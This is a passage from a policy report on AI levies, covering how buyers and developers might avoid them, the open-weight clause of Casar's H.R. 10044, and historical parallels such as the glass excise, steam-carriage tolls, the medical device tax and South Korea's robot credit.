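A levy that counted internal tokens at market value, as Casar's bill might under the wider reading, would reduce the advantage of keeping a model in-house. The government would then have to price a model that isn't sold outside the company.

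## Buyers and developers that move out of the levy's reach

A developer can avoid a levy on sales by keeping its best model in-house. Buyers can avoid one by switching to a foreign provider or by running an open-weight model themselves, and developers can move their research or data centres abroad.

Suppose the accounting firm that sorts invoices stops buying from an American developer and either switches to a Chinese provider or downloads an open-weight model. In both cases the firm still uses AI, so diffusion continues, but the American developer loses the sale. If the firm switches to the Chinese provider, that provider has more money for its own research. If it downloads the open-weight model, most of the money goes to whoever supplies the chips and electricity. The company that trained the model may receive nothing, in which case no rival developer gains the revenue that the American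 one lost.

When a developer moves its research or data centres to another country, its customers may not notice, and frontier research slows only as much as the move disrupts it.

### Charging the levy where the user is

Irwin and colleagues want governments to collect a token tax where people use the tokens, not where the model runs. Value-added taxes on digital services already work this way, and about 170 countries have a value-added tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). A foreign company that sells software to a German household charges German tax, using evidence such as the billing address to locate the customer. A business customer usually reports the tax itself.

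Suppose Congress put a 10% levy on AI sold to American users. A firm that buys $100 of AI from Anthropic pays a $10 levy whether the model runs in Virginia or Brazil. If it instead spends $50 with Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, it pays $5. Neither developer can avoid the levy by moving its data centres or its headquarters.

The $5 could be hard to collect, though. Irwin and colleagues rely on cloud companies to report the tax, and a Chinese cloud company with no American business has little reason to cooperate. Congress could make the American buyer report the purchase instead. A bank with outside auditors would probably comply, but a freelance programmer might not. A multinational could also buy through a foreign office and let its American staff use the account.

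Self-hosting, in which a firm runs a downloaded model on chips it owns or rents, is harder to tax. The government knows where the firm is, but the firm hasn't bought any tokens. Irwin and colleagues list self-hosted models among the problems researchers still have to solve.

A levy on domestic chips or electricity has the opposite strengths.

| What the buyer or developer does | Levy on sales to domestic users | Levy on domestic chips or electricity |
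|---|---|---|
| Buyer switches to a provider whose chips are abroad | Still applies, if someone reports the sale | Avoided |
| Buyer runs an open-weight model at home | Avoided | Still applies |
| Buyer runs an open-weight model on chips abroad | Avoided | Avoided |
| Developer serves domestic customers from abroad | Still applies | Avoided |
| Developer moves its research abroad | No change, since it didn't tax research | Avoided |

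### The open-weight clause in H.R. 10044

Casar's bill, H.R. 10044, has a special rule for open-weight models. The company deploying such a model would pay the tax if it uses the model "to reduce workforce costs", according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. Suppose a firm that sells no AI services uses an open-weight model for this purpose and processes tokens that would have cost $1 million from a commercial host. The revenue calculation gives zero, but the firm would owe $20,000 at the starting rate of 2% on tokens.

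The sponsor's summary doesn't explain how the government would prove a firm's purpose. The best evidence would be an internal document in which managers justified the model by the salaries it would save. Layoffs in a department soon after it adopted the model would be weaker evidence, because they might have happened anyway. Other bills could supply some of the data. Osmonbekov reports that one would require large employers to tell the Labor Department about AI-related layoffs, and another would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor. But employers would have a reason to cite another cause for a layoff if citing AI meant they owed the tax.

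Many firms also save on labour without dismissing anyone. An accounting firm might double its business with the same ten clerks instead of hiring ten more. Another might not replace two clerks who retire, and a third might cancel its contract with an outside bookkeeper. If all of these count as reducing workforce costs, the clause covers most business use of open-weight models, since saving staff time is a common reason to buy software, but it covers very little if only layoffs count. Congress could presume that business use reduces workforce costs unless the firm shows otherwise, but for a bill of $20,000 neither side would want to spend much arguing about what the firm would have done without the model.

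It is also unclear who counts as the deployer when a firm pays someone else to run the model. PRIA lists companies that sell access to a large model, or modify one, among those that would owe the tax. On that reading, a commercial host would pay tax on its sales, and a bank that adapted a downloaded model to its own documents might owe tax too. If the sponsor's wording applied to hosts, their tax could depend on why each customer wanted the model, which the hosts don't know.

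The rule treats open and closed models differently even when firms use them for the same work. A hospital that uses a closed model to check for dangerous drug combinations would pay part of the levy through a higher price. If it used an open-weight model instead and saved no labour, it would pay no levy.

### How close the alternatives are

A levy does little to push buyers towards open-weight models if those models can't do the work. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days each open-weight model trails closed ones, based on when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of test results. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

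Other measures give a wider gap. Epoch AI found that the gap on its own index has averaged four months since January 2026. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on material resembling public tests, so the private results are probably a better guide to how a model handles a buyer's own work.

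The gap also depends heavily on the task. Amazon (2026) took software tasks from its own businesses, kept them out of Ergo's training, and tested Ergo and its rivals on them.

| Test, as reported by Amazon | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks | 86.2 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 84.4 |
| Amazon's own software tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
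| Amazon's very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

Amazon has an interest in making Ergo look good, so Ergo's poor results against the closed models are more believable. A firm that wants reports drafted could switch with almost no loss, but a firm that has an agent work alone on a very large software project would lose a lot.

Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes a market in which buyers save a great deal once an open model can do a particular task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A levy would therefore speed up buyers' existing shift to open models for older, more routine work. That work also gives developers the least reason to build the next model.

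Open-weight models are cheaper, but token prices can exaggerate the difference. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Amazon's cloud service sells Ergo for $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, and eight other hosts also offer it (*Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). Yet in Amazon's own test, Ergo cost $1.41 per task, only 11% less than Kimi's $1.58, probably because Ergo used more tokens.

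### The levy rate at which switching pays

Suppose a job costs $100 on Opus 5.5 and $50 on Kimi, with both models using the same number of tokens. A firm chooses Opus if the better result is worth at least $50 more to it. Say it is worth $60 more.

If the levy applies only to Opus and the developer passes it on in full, the firm switches to Kimi once the levy exceeds $10, a rate of 10%. If the levy applies to both models, each 1% adds $1 to the price of Opus and 50 cents to the price of Kimi, so the price difference reaches $60 at a rate of 20%. Both thresholds double if sellers pass on only half of the levy.

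Firms differ in how much they value quality. Suppose 100 firms each have one such job, and the value they place on the better result is spread evenly between $50 and $150. Suppose also, for the table, that sellers pass on the whole levy and every firm still gets the job done.

| Levy | Firms that switch if Kimi is untaxed | Government collects | Firms that switch if both are taxed | Government collects |
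|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 | $291 | 1.5 | $298 |
| 10% | 10 | $900 | 5 | $975 |
| 50% | 50 | $2,500 | 25 | $4,375 |
| 100% | 100 | $0 | 50 | $7,500 |

With Kimi untaxed, revenue peaks at a levy rate of 50%. That rate falls quickly as open-weight models improve. If the better result were worth only $50 to $70, revenue would peak at a rate of 10%, and at 20% every firm would have switched.

Switching also limits how much a levy can slow adoption. The firm that values the better result at $60 loses $10 by moving to an untaxed Kimi, so the levy can't cost it more than $10, however high the rate. A higher rate further reduces the closed developer's sales but doesn't stop any more of these firms from using AI.

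If a tenth of the illustrative developer's customers switch, its margin falls from 60 to 54, just as it would if they stopped using AI. If the developer funds research from that margin and its research budget normally doubles every year, the budget reaches any given size about eight weeks later, even though those customers all still use AI.

Fewer firms would probably switch than these examples suggest. Many OpenRouter customers who passed up a 90% saving from open-weight models in 2025 would also accept a 10% levy.

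Self-hosting the model also has large fixed costs. Even in compressed form, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Renting sixteen data-centre chips at $4 an hour each costs about $560,000 a year, and with engineers the total might be $1 million. A firm would self-host if buying the same tokens from a commercial host cost more than that. A 10% levy on hosted models lowers the break-even point to about $910,000 in pre-levy spending, so it changes the decision only for firms that would have spent between $910,000 and $1 million.

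Few firms spend that much, but the leading developers get most of their business revenue from a few heavy users, so they could lose a lot of it even if hardly any firms self-hosted.

### Whether taxed development goes elsewhere

Whether a tax would drive development abroad, as Senator Rounds and ITIF expect, depends on what is taxed. An American developer could avoid a levy on American chips or electricity by moving abroad, but it would owe a levy on sales to American users wherever it was based.

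ITIF's evidence is that AI companies have begun looking abroad for data-centre sites, with Brazil and Mexico attracting investment and the United Arab Emirates hoping to become a hub. But ITIF attributes this to resistance from state and federal policymakers, and it doesn't estimate how many projects a tax would move. Companies that can't get permission to build at home have a stronger reason to leave than companies facing slightly higher costs.

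A small electricity tax would probably move few data centres, because no company would accept much delay to avoid it. A 100-megawatt centre running all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would cost about $9 million a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that opening such a centre a year late costs its American owner about $550 million.

A 10% levy on chips would be harder to ignore. If the centre held 50,000 chips at $40,000 each, the levy would be $200 million. By the same estimates, building in Germany takes 18 months longer than in the United States, and that delay would cost the owner far more than the levy. Building in the Emirates takes about two months less than in the United States. A developer that could get power, permission and chips there might well build there, but its researchers could stay in California and use the data centre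 remotely. American electricity suppliers and builders would lose business, but the levy would hardly slow research.

Researchers are less mobile than money. Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2016), in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, used patent records to track top inventors across countries. When the share of income that inventors kept after tax fell by 1%, the number of top foreign inventors in a country fell by about 1%, but the number of top domestic ones by only about 0.03%. Inventors also responded less to a country's taxes if their employer did more of its research there. These results concern income tax, which researchers pay themselves. A levy on AI sales or chips would give them no direct reason to move, though some might follow an employer that moved. Foreign researchers, who are common in American AI laboratories, would probably be the most willing to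 leave.

Rounds told Roll Call that he would rather have decisions about AI made in America than in China. Chinese developers could gain American customers if Congress failed to tax foreign sellers. But they are short of chips as well as money, and more revenue wouldn't remove American export controls on chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that the export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy.

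### American retaliation

Other countries' levies on AI would fall largely on American developers, and the United States has threatened to retaliate against similar taxes. In June 2026 President Donald Trump promised a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies. The tariff would override existing trade deals, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026).

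Suppose a country's firms and households buy $10 billion of AI a year from American developers, and the country exports $100 billion of goods to the United States. A 3% levy would raise $300 million. A 100% American tariff on those exports would double their price for American importers, which could easily cost the country many times what the levy raises. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

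The threat may be hard to carry out. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law, and the replacement he announced that day could last only 150 days. Binkley (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports*, notes that earlier administrations used another trade law for their inquiries into digital services taxes, and that it was unclear how Trump would act this time. Britain has had such a tax, on large platforms' revenue from British users, since 2020. The administration has kept up the pressure in other ways, and in July it announced an investigation of the European Union over fines on American technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

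If the threat deters other governments, an American levy might be the only large one. If foreign customers provide 40% of the illustrative developer's sales, a 10% levy on American users alone would come to 6 instead of 10, and the effect on the developer's research budget would shrink in proportion.

### What happens to the developers behind

If the leading developers slow down, a rival behind them might reach the next capability first, depending on how much it relies on the leaders' work.

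Epoch AI considers how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up. It could discover better methods itself, but testing ideas takes compute, and the leaders also have excellent researchers. It could also copy methods that the leaders have shown to work, or train its model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes compute go several times further, which narrows a tenfold gap without closing it. Copying and distillation both require another developer to have built the better model first.

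Distillation would also become harder if a levy encouraged leaders to keep their best models private. Recent events offer weak evidence of how much this might matter. According to an opinion column, DoNews' *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, Chinese developers released little of note for about two months in autumn 2026, after Anthropic and others had strengthened their defences against distillation. Kimi K3.1 Pro then nearly matched the best closed models on several tests. The lull was short and may have been a coincidence.

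Suppose followers are normally 13 weeks behind the leaders, roughly Raschka's figure for Kimi, and a levy delays all the leaders. If followers don't depend on the leaders at all, they continue at their old pace. If they depend on them completely, they are delayed by as much as the leaders are. The worldwide delay to a new capability is the time between when the leaders would have reached it without the levy and when either group first reaches it.

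| Delay to the leaders | Worldwide delay if followers are independent | If followers lose half as much time as the leaders | If followers are fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 26 weeks | 13 weeks | 26 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 52 weeks | 13 weeks | 39 weeks | 52 weeks |

A levy that delays the leaders by ten weeks therefore delays the worldwide frontier by ten weeks, even if followers are completely independent, because followers who start 13 weeks behind would still be three weeks short of catching up. For ITIF's claim that an American tax would not hinder global development to hold, followers would have to be much closer, or speed up considerably with the customers they gained. The claim is more plausible for a levy that delays the leaders by six months or a year. Even then, the real lag is probably longer than 13 weeks, since Raschka counts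 only public models and the leaders have stronger ones in-house.

If followers depend on the leaders, the levy eventually affects even buyers who escaped it. A firm that switched to Moonshot's Kimi to avoid the levy would wait longer for the next open-weight model, because Moonshot would have less to copy.

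## Past levies on new technologies

No government has charged an AI levy for long enough to test these estimates of delay. But governments have taxed other technologies that were still improving, and records from some of those levies show how use or research changed, though fewer cover both.

### The glass excise

Britain charged a duty on glass from 1745 to 1845. Excise officers supervised production, and makers paid the highest rates on plate glass and on flint glass, the clear lead glass used for tableware and lenses. Ross (1982), in *The Development of the Glass Industry on the Rivers Tyne and Wear*, describes how the duty changed what people bought and how makers worked.

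The duty mainly reduced the use of cheap glass, because it made up a large share of the price. The London maker Apsley Pellatt told an official inquiry in 1835 that poorer customers could not afford pressed glass, an imitation of expensive cut glass. But builders had no real alternative to crown glass, the ordinary window glass, so they bought nearly as much of it as they would have without the duty. The glassmaker William Cuthbert predicted that repealing the duty would raise consumption by only 5%, while repealing a separate tax on windows would raise it by 30% to 40%. A fixed charge per token would also affect the cheapest products most.

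The glass duty also kept an outdated product on the market. Broad glass, a poor seventeenth-century type of window glass, was taxed at a lower rate than crown glass. One broad glass maker told the inquiry that he would go out of business if Parliament repealed the duty, because crown glass would then be just as cheap.

Excise supervision may have hindered improvement more than the duty itself did. Charles Mulvaney, a Dublin manufacturer, said he had to give the officers sixty or seventy notices a week and risked a fine of £200 to £500 for each one he missed. In 1814 the Board of Excise prosecuted Pellatt and John Green for adding a partition to control the temperature in an oven where finished glass cooled slowly. The Board argued that the partition broke a rule allowing such ovens only one mouth, and it won the case even though nobody had evidence that Pellatt and Green had avoided any duty.

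Because the tax rates differed, Parliament also limited the sizes and thicknesses of glass to stop makers from selling one type as another. When a plate-glass maker named Cookson tried to make thick "bullseyes" for ships, complaints from flint-glass makers ended the attempt. A maker who improved a cheap type of glass could also face a higher tax. The scientist Michael Faraday's letter *Faraday to Jacob Herbert 21 October 1840* describes glass made from crown-glass materials that was so good some of the trade asked officials to tax it at the flint-glass rate.

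The clearest damage was slower adoption of a technique that foreign makers already used. Continental glassmakers blew glass into large cylinders and flattened them into sheets, which gave bigger panes than crown glass. Ross says an 1809 rule on cooling ovens prevented British makers from producing one such glass, German sheet, and that R. L. Chance introduced it only in 1832. A shortage of skilled workers also held back cylinder glass. Even so, England was the only European country where crown glass was still the usual window glass in mid-century.

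### Optical glass

A good telescope lens needs flint glass without streaks, and a maker might have to melt many batches to get a suitable piece. In February 1846 the council of the Royal Astronomical Society welcomed the end of the tax on glass, which it called "an astronomical window tax". The council said the regulations had made experiments on optical glass "almost impracticable, and a great deal too expensive", according to the *History of the Royal Astronomical Society*.

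The way officers measured flint glass helps explain the expense. From 1825 they based the duty on the molten glass in the pot, so a maker could no longer use only the best of a batch and remelt the rest free of duty. If a tenth of a batch was clear enough for lenses, the duty on each usable pound was ten times the official rate, before any allowance for waste. A duty on finished lenses would not have taxed the rejected glass. Similarly, a levy on computing operations covers the models that a laboratory discards, while a levy on sales does not.

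But better lenses faced other obstacles besides the excise, and some research continued despite it. Faraday spent several years working on optical glass for an official committee. In *The Bakerian Lecture--On the Manufacture of Glass for Optical Purposes*, he says the committee's furnaces were built at the Royal Institution in September 1827 and that experiments had gone on constantly since. He gave up the work in 1831 to study electricity, according to *Michael Faraday glassmaker* (1989).

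According to an old account on Glassian, a website about glass, Faraday considered the usual British materials excellent and thought the main improvement needed was mechanical. He removed streaks from his own heavy glass by stirring it constantly. Georges Bontemps, a French maker who also used stirring, won a French prize in 1840 for his optical flint glass. His success could be explained by his method or by the fact that the British excise did not apply to him.

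Parliament had also tried to accommodate experiments. In June 1840 a member proposed that two scientists and two excise officers work out how to relax the rules for people trying to improve glass, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The Chancellor of the Exchequer replied that he had introduced clauses two years earlier to make optical experiments easier. Either those clauses worked and the astronomers' complaint in 1846 was partly out of date, or exempting research was harder than the Chancellor had hoped, perhaps because officers feared that makers would pass off ordinary production as an experiment.

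The excise probably discouraged private makers from experimenting, though nobody measured how much research it prevented. According to an old history of glassmaking, also on Glassian, the 1845 repeal was the greatest stimulus the English industry ever received, but that claim is about how much glass makers produced.

### Tolls on steam carriages

In 1831 Sir Charles Dance ran a steam carriage built by Goldsworthy Gurney between Gloucester and Cheltenham. It covered the nine miles in just under an hour and ran four times a day, according to a Victorian magazine article on Dickens Journals Online. The carriages used turnpikes, which were toll roads maintained by local trusts. Several trusts obtained acts of Parliament that set special tolls for steam carriages.

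According to Hansard, a speaker in the Commons in 1834 put the steam-carriage tolls at ten to twelve times the toll on a four-horse coach. If ordinary tolls took 10% of a coach's fares, a steam carriage that collected the same fares would have owed 100% to 120% of them. Gurney petitioned Parliament in July 1831, complaining that the tolls would amount to a prohibition.

A Commons committee investigated and sided with him. It recommended suspending the unfavourable tolls for three years and letting the trusts instead charge a rate the committee had worked out. The Commons passed a bill to change the tolls, but the Lords rejected it. In 1836 the Marquess of Salisbury resisted another relief bill in the Lords because he wanted a committee to hear from people whose interests it might harm.

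The service lasted about three months, according to Commercial Motor's *Auto Carriages a Century Ago*, which blames the tolls and speed restrictions for ending it. The article says that receipts could not cover the tolls, but also that somebody spread stones on the road so thickly that they disabled the machinery. The tolls may well have been enough to close this route by themselves, but lower tolls might not have saved it, since the trust's allies were prepared to stop the carriage by other means too.

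The effect on the inventors is less certain. Commercial Motor says Gurney became disheartened and turned to railways, which were growing in popularity. Railways offered an inventor of steam engines a larger market, so he might have moved to them anyway. Walter Hancock kept building steam carriages in London. An 1832 prospectus, now held by the Science Museum Group, invited investors into a London and Paddington company using his carriage and quoted the committee's report as a selling point. The tolls also seem to have become less of a problem within a few years.

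Much of the case against the tolls comes from people with something to gain, since an inventor whose business has failed has a reason to blame the government instead of his machine. In an 1836 book quoted by Grace's Guide, an industrial history website, the steam carriage developer Francis Maceroni blamed a conspiracy of coach owners, country gentlemen and magistrates.

Tolls on each journey could affect research because the inventors learned by driving on public roads, so the tolls also applied to their experiments. Hancock had run a short service in February 1831 mainly to gain operating experience. An AI developer can run most of its experiments in a data centre without selling anything, so a levy on sales would not charge it for them. The levy would be more like the tolls for a small company that has to put its product in front of customers to find out whether it works.

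### The medical device tax

The closest modern parallel to an AI levy is the 2.3% tax that the United States charged on medical devices from January 2013 to the end of 2015. It applied to products ranging from syringes to arterial stents. Its rate was between the 2% and 3% rates in Casar's bill. Like the bill's 3% calculation, it was a tax on sales, so companies owed it whether or not they made a profit. A start-up with $10 million of taxable sales and no profit owed $230,000, even if it owed no income tax. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that the industry expected the tax to be hardest on such companies.

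The Congressional Research Service's *The Medical Device Excise Tax* predicted that most of the tax would be passed on in higher prices instead of reducing profits, and that the industry's output and employment would fall by no more than 0.2%. It predicted small effects because the tax rate was low, about half of output was exempt, and demand for health care responds little to price.

These figures imply a very low price elasticity. If the whole fall came from the half of output that the tax covered, that half shrank by at most 0.4% when its price rose by about 2.3%, which gives an elasticity of at most about 0.17 in magnitude. With the central assumption of −1 for AI, the same price rise would reduce use by about 2.3%, nearly six times as much. Surgeons don't implant fewer stents when the price rises slightly, but an accounting firm can easily stop using a model for jobs that were barely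 worthwhile.

*Impact of the excise tax on firm R&D and performance* (Lee, 2018) uses company accounts from 2006 to 2015 to compare device makers with other high-technology companies before and after the tax began. It finds that the tax reduced research spending by $34 million, sales by $188 million, gross margins by $375 million and earnings by $68 million. Research spending therefore fell by about 18 cents for each dollar of lost sales, whereas in the vaccine study it rose by 6 cents for each dollar of expected sales.

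The size of the effect depends on whether the $188 million fall in sales and the $34 million fall in research spending are industry totals or averages per company. Tax Foundation's *New Research Provides More Reasons to Repeal the Medical Device Tax* treats the $34 million as an industry total. If the industry's taxable and exempt sales came to a round $100 billion, $188 million would be 0.19% of them, which matches the Congressional Research Service's prediction. But a comparison based on company accounts usually gives the average change at each company. In that case, $188 million would be 2.3% of sales for a company that sells about $8 billion a year, and the industry's total loss of research spending would be many times $34 million.

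Gross margins also fell by twice as much as sales, which can only happen if companies' cost of goods sold rose. Companies might have recorded the tax as part of that cost. If so, they absorbed much of it, contrary to the Congressional Research Service's prediction that customers would pay.

Lee's choice of comparison group also matters, because other high-technology companies include software and internet businesses, whose research may have been growing unusually fast from 2013 to 2015. If so, device makers would appear to have cut research even if they had kept to their old pace. Other medical companies are a better match in some ways, because the same health-care law affected them. A comparison with those companies, covering 2010 to 2017, did not clearly confirm the cuts that the industry had predicted.

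That law imposed the tax partly because it also extended health insurance to more people, who could then afford treatment. Supporters of the tax told Medical Xpress that the added coverage had enlarged the market for devices. If it did, the tax alone reduced research by more than a simple before-and-after comparison would show. The effect of an AI levy would be hard to measure for the same reason if Congress spent the revenue on AI for schools or hospitals.

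Companies may also have expected the tax to disappear. Congress suspended it after three years and repealed it in December 2019. A company that foresaw the repeal would have had little reason to cancel a device due for sale in 2020, so a permanent tax might have reduced research more. The Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the repeal an acknowledgement that the tax harmed investment in research, but politicians can repeal a tax because the industry dislikes it, regardless of its effect on research.

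The device tax probably reduced research somewhat, but the evidence does not establish by how much, or whether the response was closer to the 0.23% or the 1% found in the drug studies.

### Fuel prices and carbon charges

A levy can also change what researchers work on. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2012) studied several decades of car patents from 80 countries. It classed patents for internal combustion engines as "dirty" and those for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as "clean". Companies that faced higher tax-inclusive fuel prices tended to produce more clean patents and fewer dirty ones.

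Aghion and colleagues also found that a company tends to produce more clean patents if it already has many or is surrounded by others doing clean research. A fuel tax that lasted only a few years could therefore influence research long after it ended. At first, however, past research weakens the tax's effect, because most carmakers start with far more experience of combustion engines.

The European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005, requires power stations and factories above certain sizes to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. One company can be covered while a similar one isn't, because its plant is slightly larger. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) used these size limits to compare the patents of covered companies with those of similar companies outside the market. The covered companies' low-carbon innovation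 rose by as much as 10%, and their patenting of other technologies did not fall. The market had no detectable effect on patenting by companies it didn't cover, so total low-carbon innovation must have risen by much less than 10%.

In both cases companies could turn to another technology. A driver who wants to avoid fuel tax still wants a car, and a carmaker can keep that customer by developing an electric one. The tax makes research on electric cars more profitable and research on petrol engines less profitable.

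AI developers' research priorities would depend on what the levy is charged on. Suppose a job takes 2 million tokens at $1 per million, and a developer finds a way to do it with 1 million. Without a levy, the customer saves $1. With a fixed charge of 50 cents per million tokens, the customer saves $1.50, so the discovery is worth 50% more to customers. With a 10% levy on the price, it is worth only 10% more. A tax on electricity would similarly encourage research on chips that use less power.

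Efficiency research would improve the taxed technology rather than replace it the way electric cars replace petrol ones. A method that halves the computation needed for each answer can also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. A levy that moved researchers from other work to efficiency could therefore leave the pace of frontier development unchanged or even increase it. It would slow frontier development only if the researchers' previous work had been more useful to it, or if the developer's lost income outweighed the gain from efficiency.

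A closer counterpart to the clean car would be a kind of AI that legislators want more of and customers would accept in place of more heavily taxed kinds. Legislators might set a lower rate for tools that help workers than for agents that replace them, or for specialised systems than for general ones. Officials can usually tell an electric car from a petrol one by inspecting it, but the same AI model can help one accountant and replace another, as the difficulties with the "workforce costs" rule in Casar's bill suggest. Unless the law could reliably distinguish these uses, developers would put their effort into relabelling products instead of changing their research.

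### South Korea's automation credit

South Korea came close to taxing automation in 2018, when it reduced a tax credit for companies that bought automated equipment, including industrial robots. Companies that bought robots still got a tax break, but a smaller one, although newspapers called the change the first robot tax.

According to Braun's *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (2026), the credit fell from 5% to 3% of the purchase price for medium-sized companies and from 3% to 1% for large ones, but stayed at 7% for small ones. A medium-sized company that spent $100,000 on robots received $3,000 instead of $5,000, equivalent to a price rise of about 2%.

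Small companies kept the full credit, so they provide a comparison. Braun and co-authors found that robot installations fell by more in industries where the cut affected a larger share of companies. They also compared South Korean industries with the same industries in Japan. Japan is also a heavy user of robots, but it had only about 400 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2021, compared with 1,000 in South Korea. After the change, South Korean industries installed 28% to 30% fewer robots a year relative to their Japanese counterparts. The estimated fall is not statistically significant when measured in numbers of robots instead of percentages.

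This is a very large response to a 2% change in price. Taken at face value, each 1% rise in price reduced installations by about 15%, compared with a fall of about 1% in AI use under the central assumption. Robots last for years, which explains some of the difference. A factory can postpone buying one and keep using its old machines, but a company that uses AI every day has to keep buying tokens. Braun points to other studies in which modest tax changes also had large effects on equipment purchases. In one, ending a scheme that let companies deduct 40% of an investment's cost early reduced investment by 17% to 20%.

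Other policies probably contributed. South Korea's new government had promised to reduce inequality, and along with the automation credit it cut credits for large companies' research and for safety equipment. These changes may have led companies to expect more. Total installations also appear to have started falling in 2017, after the government announced the cut to the automation credit but before it took effect. If that cut were the main cause, companies should have hurried to buy robots in 2017, while the credit was still at its old level.

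Japan is not a perfect comparison either, because its robot installations vary widely from year to year and it has had its own tax credits. *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) found that Japanese companies eligible for one such credit bought more robots. This supports the view that tax affects automation, but it also means changes in Japanese policy could distort a comparison between the two countries.

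Braun also examines investment by individual South Korean companies. Their accounts do not list robots separately, so the figures cover all equipment, buildings and software. Affected companies cut this investment by about 3% of their total assets a year, relative to similar small companies. The cut came from the younger and smaller affected companies, which tend to have more trouble raising money. They reduced investment by 5% or more of their assets and did not hire more people.

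Older and larger companies increased their staff by about 4%. Their wage bills did not rise significantly, so the new workers were probably low-paid. Their sales and profits also rose, which Braun takes as a sign that the old credit had encouraged them to buy robots they didn't need. The evidence for this explanation is weak, though, because the reform had almost no measurable effect on their investment.

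The abstract of *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of Braun's paper, reports that affected companies increased employment. In Braun's paper, the average increase across all affected companies is 2% and could easily be due to chance. The findings therefore give some support to the hope that a levy on automation would protect jobs at established companies with money to spend, but not across the whole economy.

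None of this work measures research on robots. The government cut research credits for large companies at the same time, so it would be hard to tell which change caused any fall in research. Robot makers also sell abroad, so one country's tax credit affects only a small part of their market.

The results apply best to a levy on chips, which companies also buy in advance and can postpone buying. They suggest that even a small chip levy could delay some purchases, especially by companies short of money. They apply less to a levy on tokens, because customers pay for tokens as they use them.

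### Technologies that left no record

Historians can study the effect of the glass excise because the industry survived it. A levy that ended a technology at the start would have left little evidence. Suppose governments tax ten new technologies, three disappear before anyone forms a company, and the other seven lose a tenth of their sales. Someone who later studies only the seven would conclude that such taxes do little harm. Goolsbee's work on broadband faced a similar problem, because sales figures leave out people who would have subscribed but lived in towns without service.

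The surviving records also overstate some effects. Gurney, the astronomers and the device makers wrote down their complaints because they wanted Parliament or Congress to act, while inventors who weren't troubled by a tax had no reason to petition. These two biases work in opposite directions, and there is no way to know which is larger.

A comparison with another country can sometimes reveal what a levy prevented. Ross could see that Britain was missing large sheets of window glass because they were already in use elsewhere in Europe. If all the countries with leading AI developers charged the same levy, there would be no untaxed frontier for comparison.

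| Levy | Levy base | Effect on use | Effect on research | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British glass excise, 1745–1845 | Glass by type, with flint glass measured in the pot from 1825 | Less use of cheap glass, with little effect on ordinary window glass | Hindered new methods and probably private work on optical glass, though official experiments continued | Fairly good on use, weak on research because it relies on complaints and a few cases |
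| Steam-carriage tolls, 1830s | Each journey on a turnpike | Helped to end the Gloucester–Cheltenham service | Gurney moved to railways, while Hancock carried on | Fair for one route, weak on research because railways were also growing |
| US medical device tax, 2013–2015 | 2.3% of taxable sales | Predicted fall in output of at most 0.2%; Lee finds lower sales | Probably fell, by an uncertain amount | Moderate, but the result depends on the comparison group and on what the figures measure |
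| Fuel prices, including tax | Fuel | Not measured in the patent study | More clean car patents and fewer dirty ones | Good on the direction of research, less direct on tax because fuel prices also change for other reasons |
| EU carbon market, from 2005 | Carbon dioxide from larger plants | Not measured in the patent study | Up to 10% more low-carbon innovation at covered companies, with no fall in other patents | Good for covered companies |
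| South Korea's credit cut, 2018 | Purchases of automated equipment | 28% to 30% fewer robots installed relative to Japan | Not measured | Good on the direction of the effect on use, weaker on its size because other policies changed too |

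## Levies charged on research itself

A government that wants to slow frontier research could tax the computing that developers use for it. Suppose the illustrative developer spends 30 a year on research compute and pays a 10% tax only on that compute. If it keeps its total bill at 30, it can buy 27.3 of compute, or 9% less. If its research compute normally doubles every year, the tax sets it back about seven weeks. The government collects 2.7, and the tax does not directly raise the price that customers pay. By comparison, a 10% levy on sales collected 9.5 under the central assumptions, cutting research by about 6% and use by about 5%.

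A research tax might speed up diffusion at first, because developers could move chips from research to serving customers. It would slow diffusion later, because customers would have to wait longer for better or cheaper models. A government therefore needs at least two levies to slow development and diffusion each by a chosen amount.

### A rising tax, two caps and a charge on deployment

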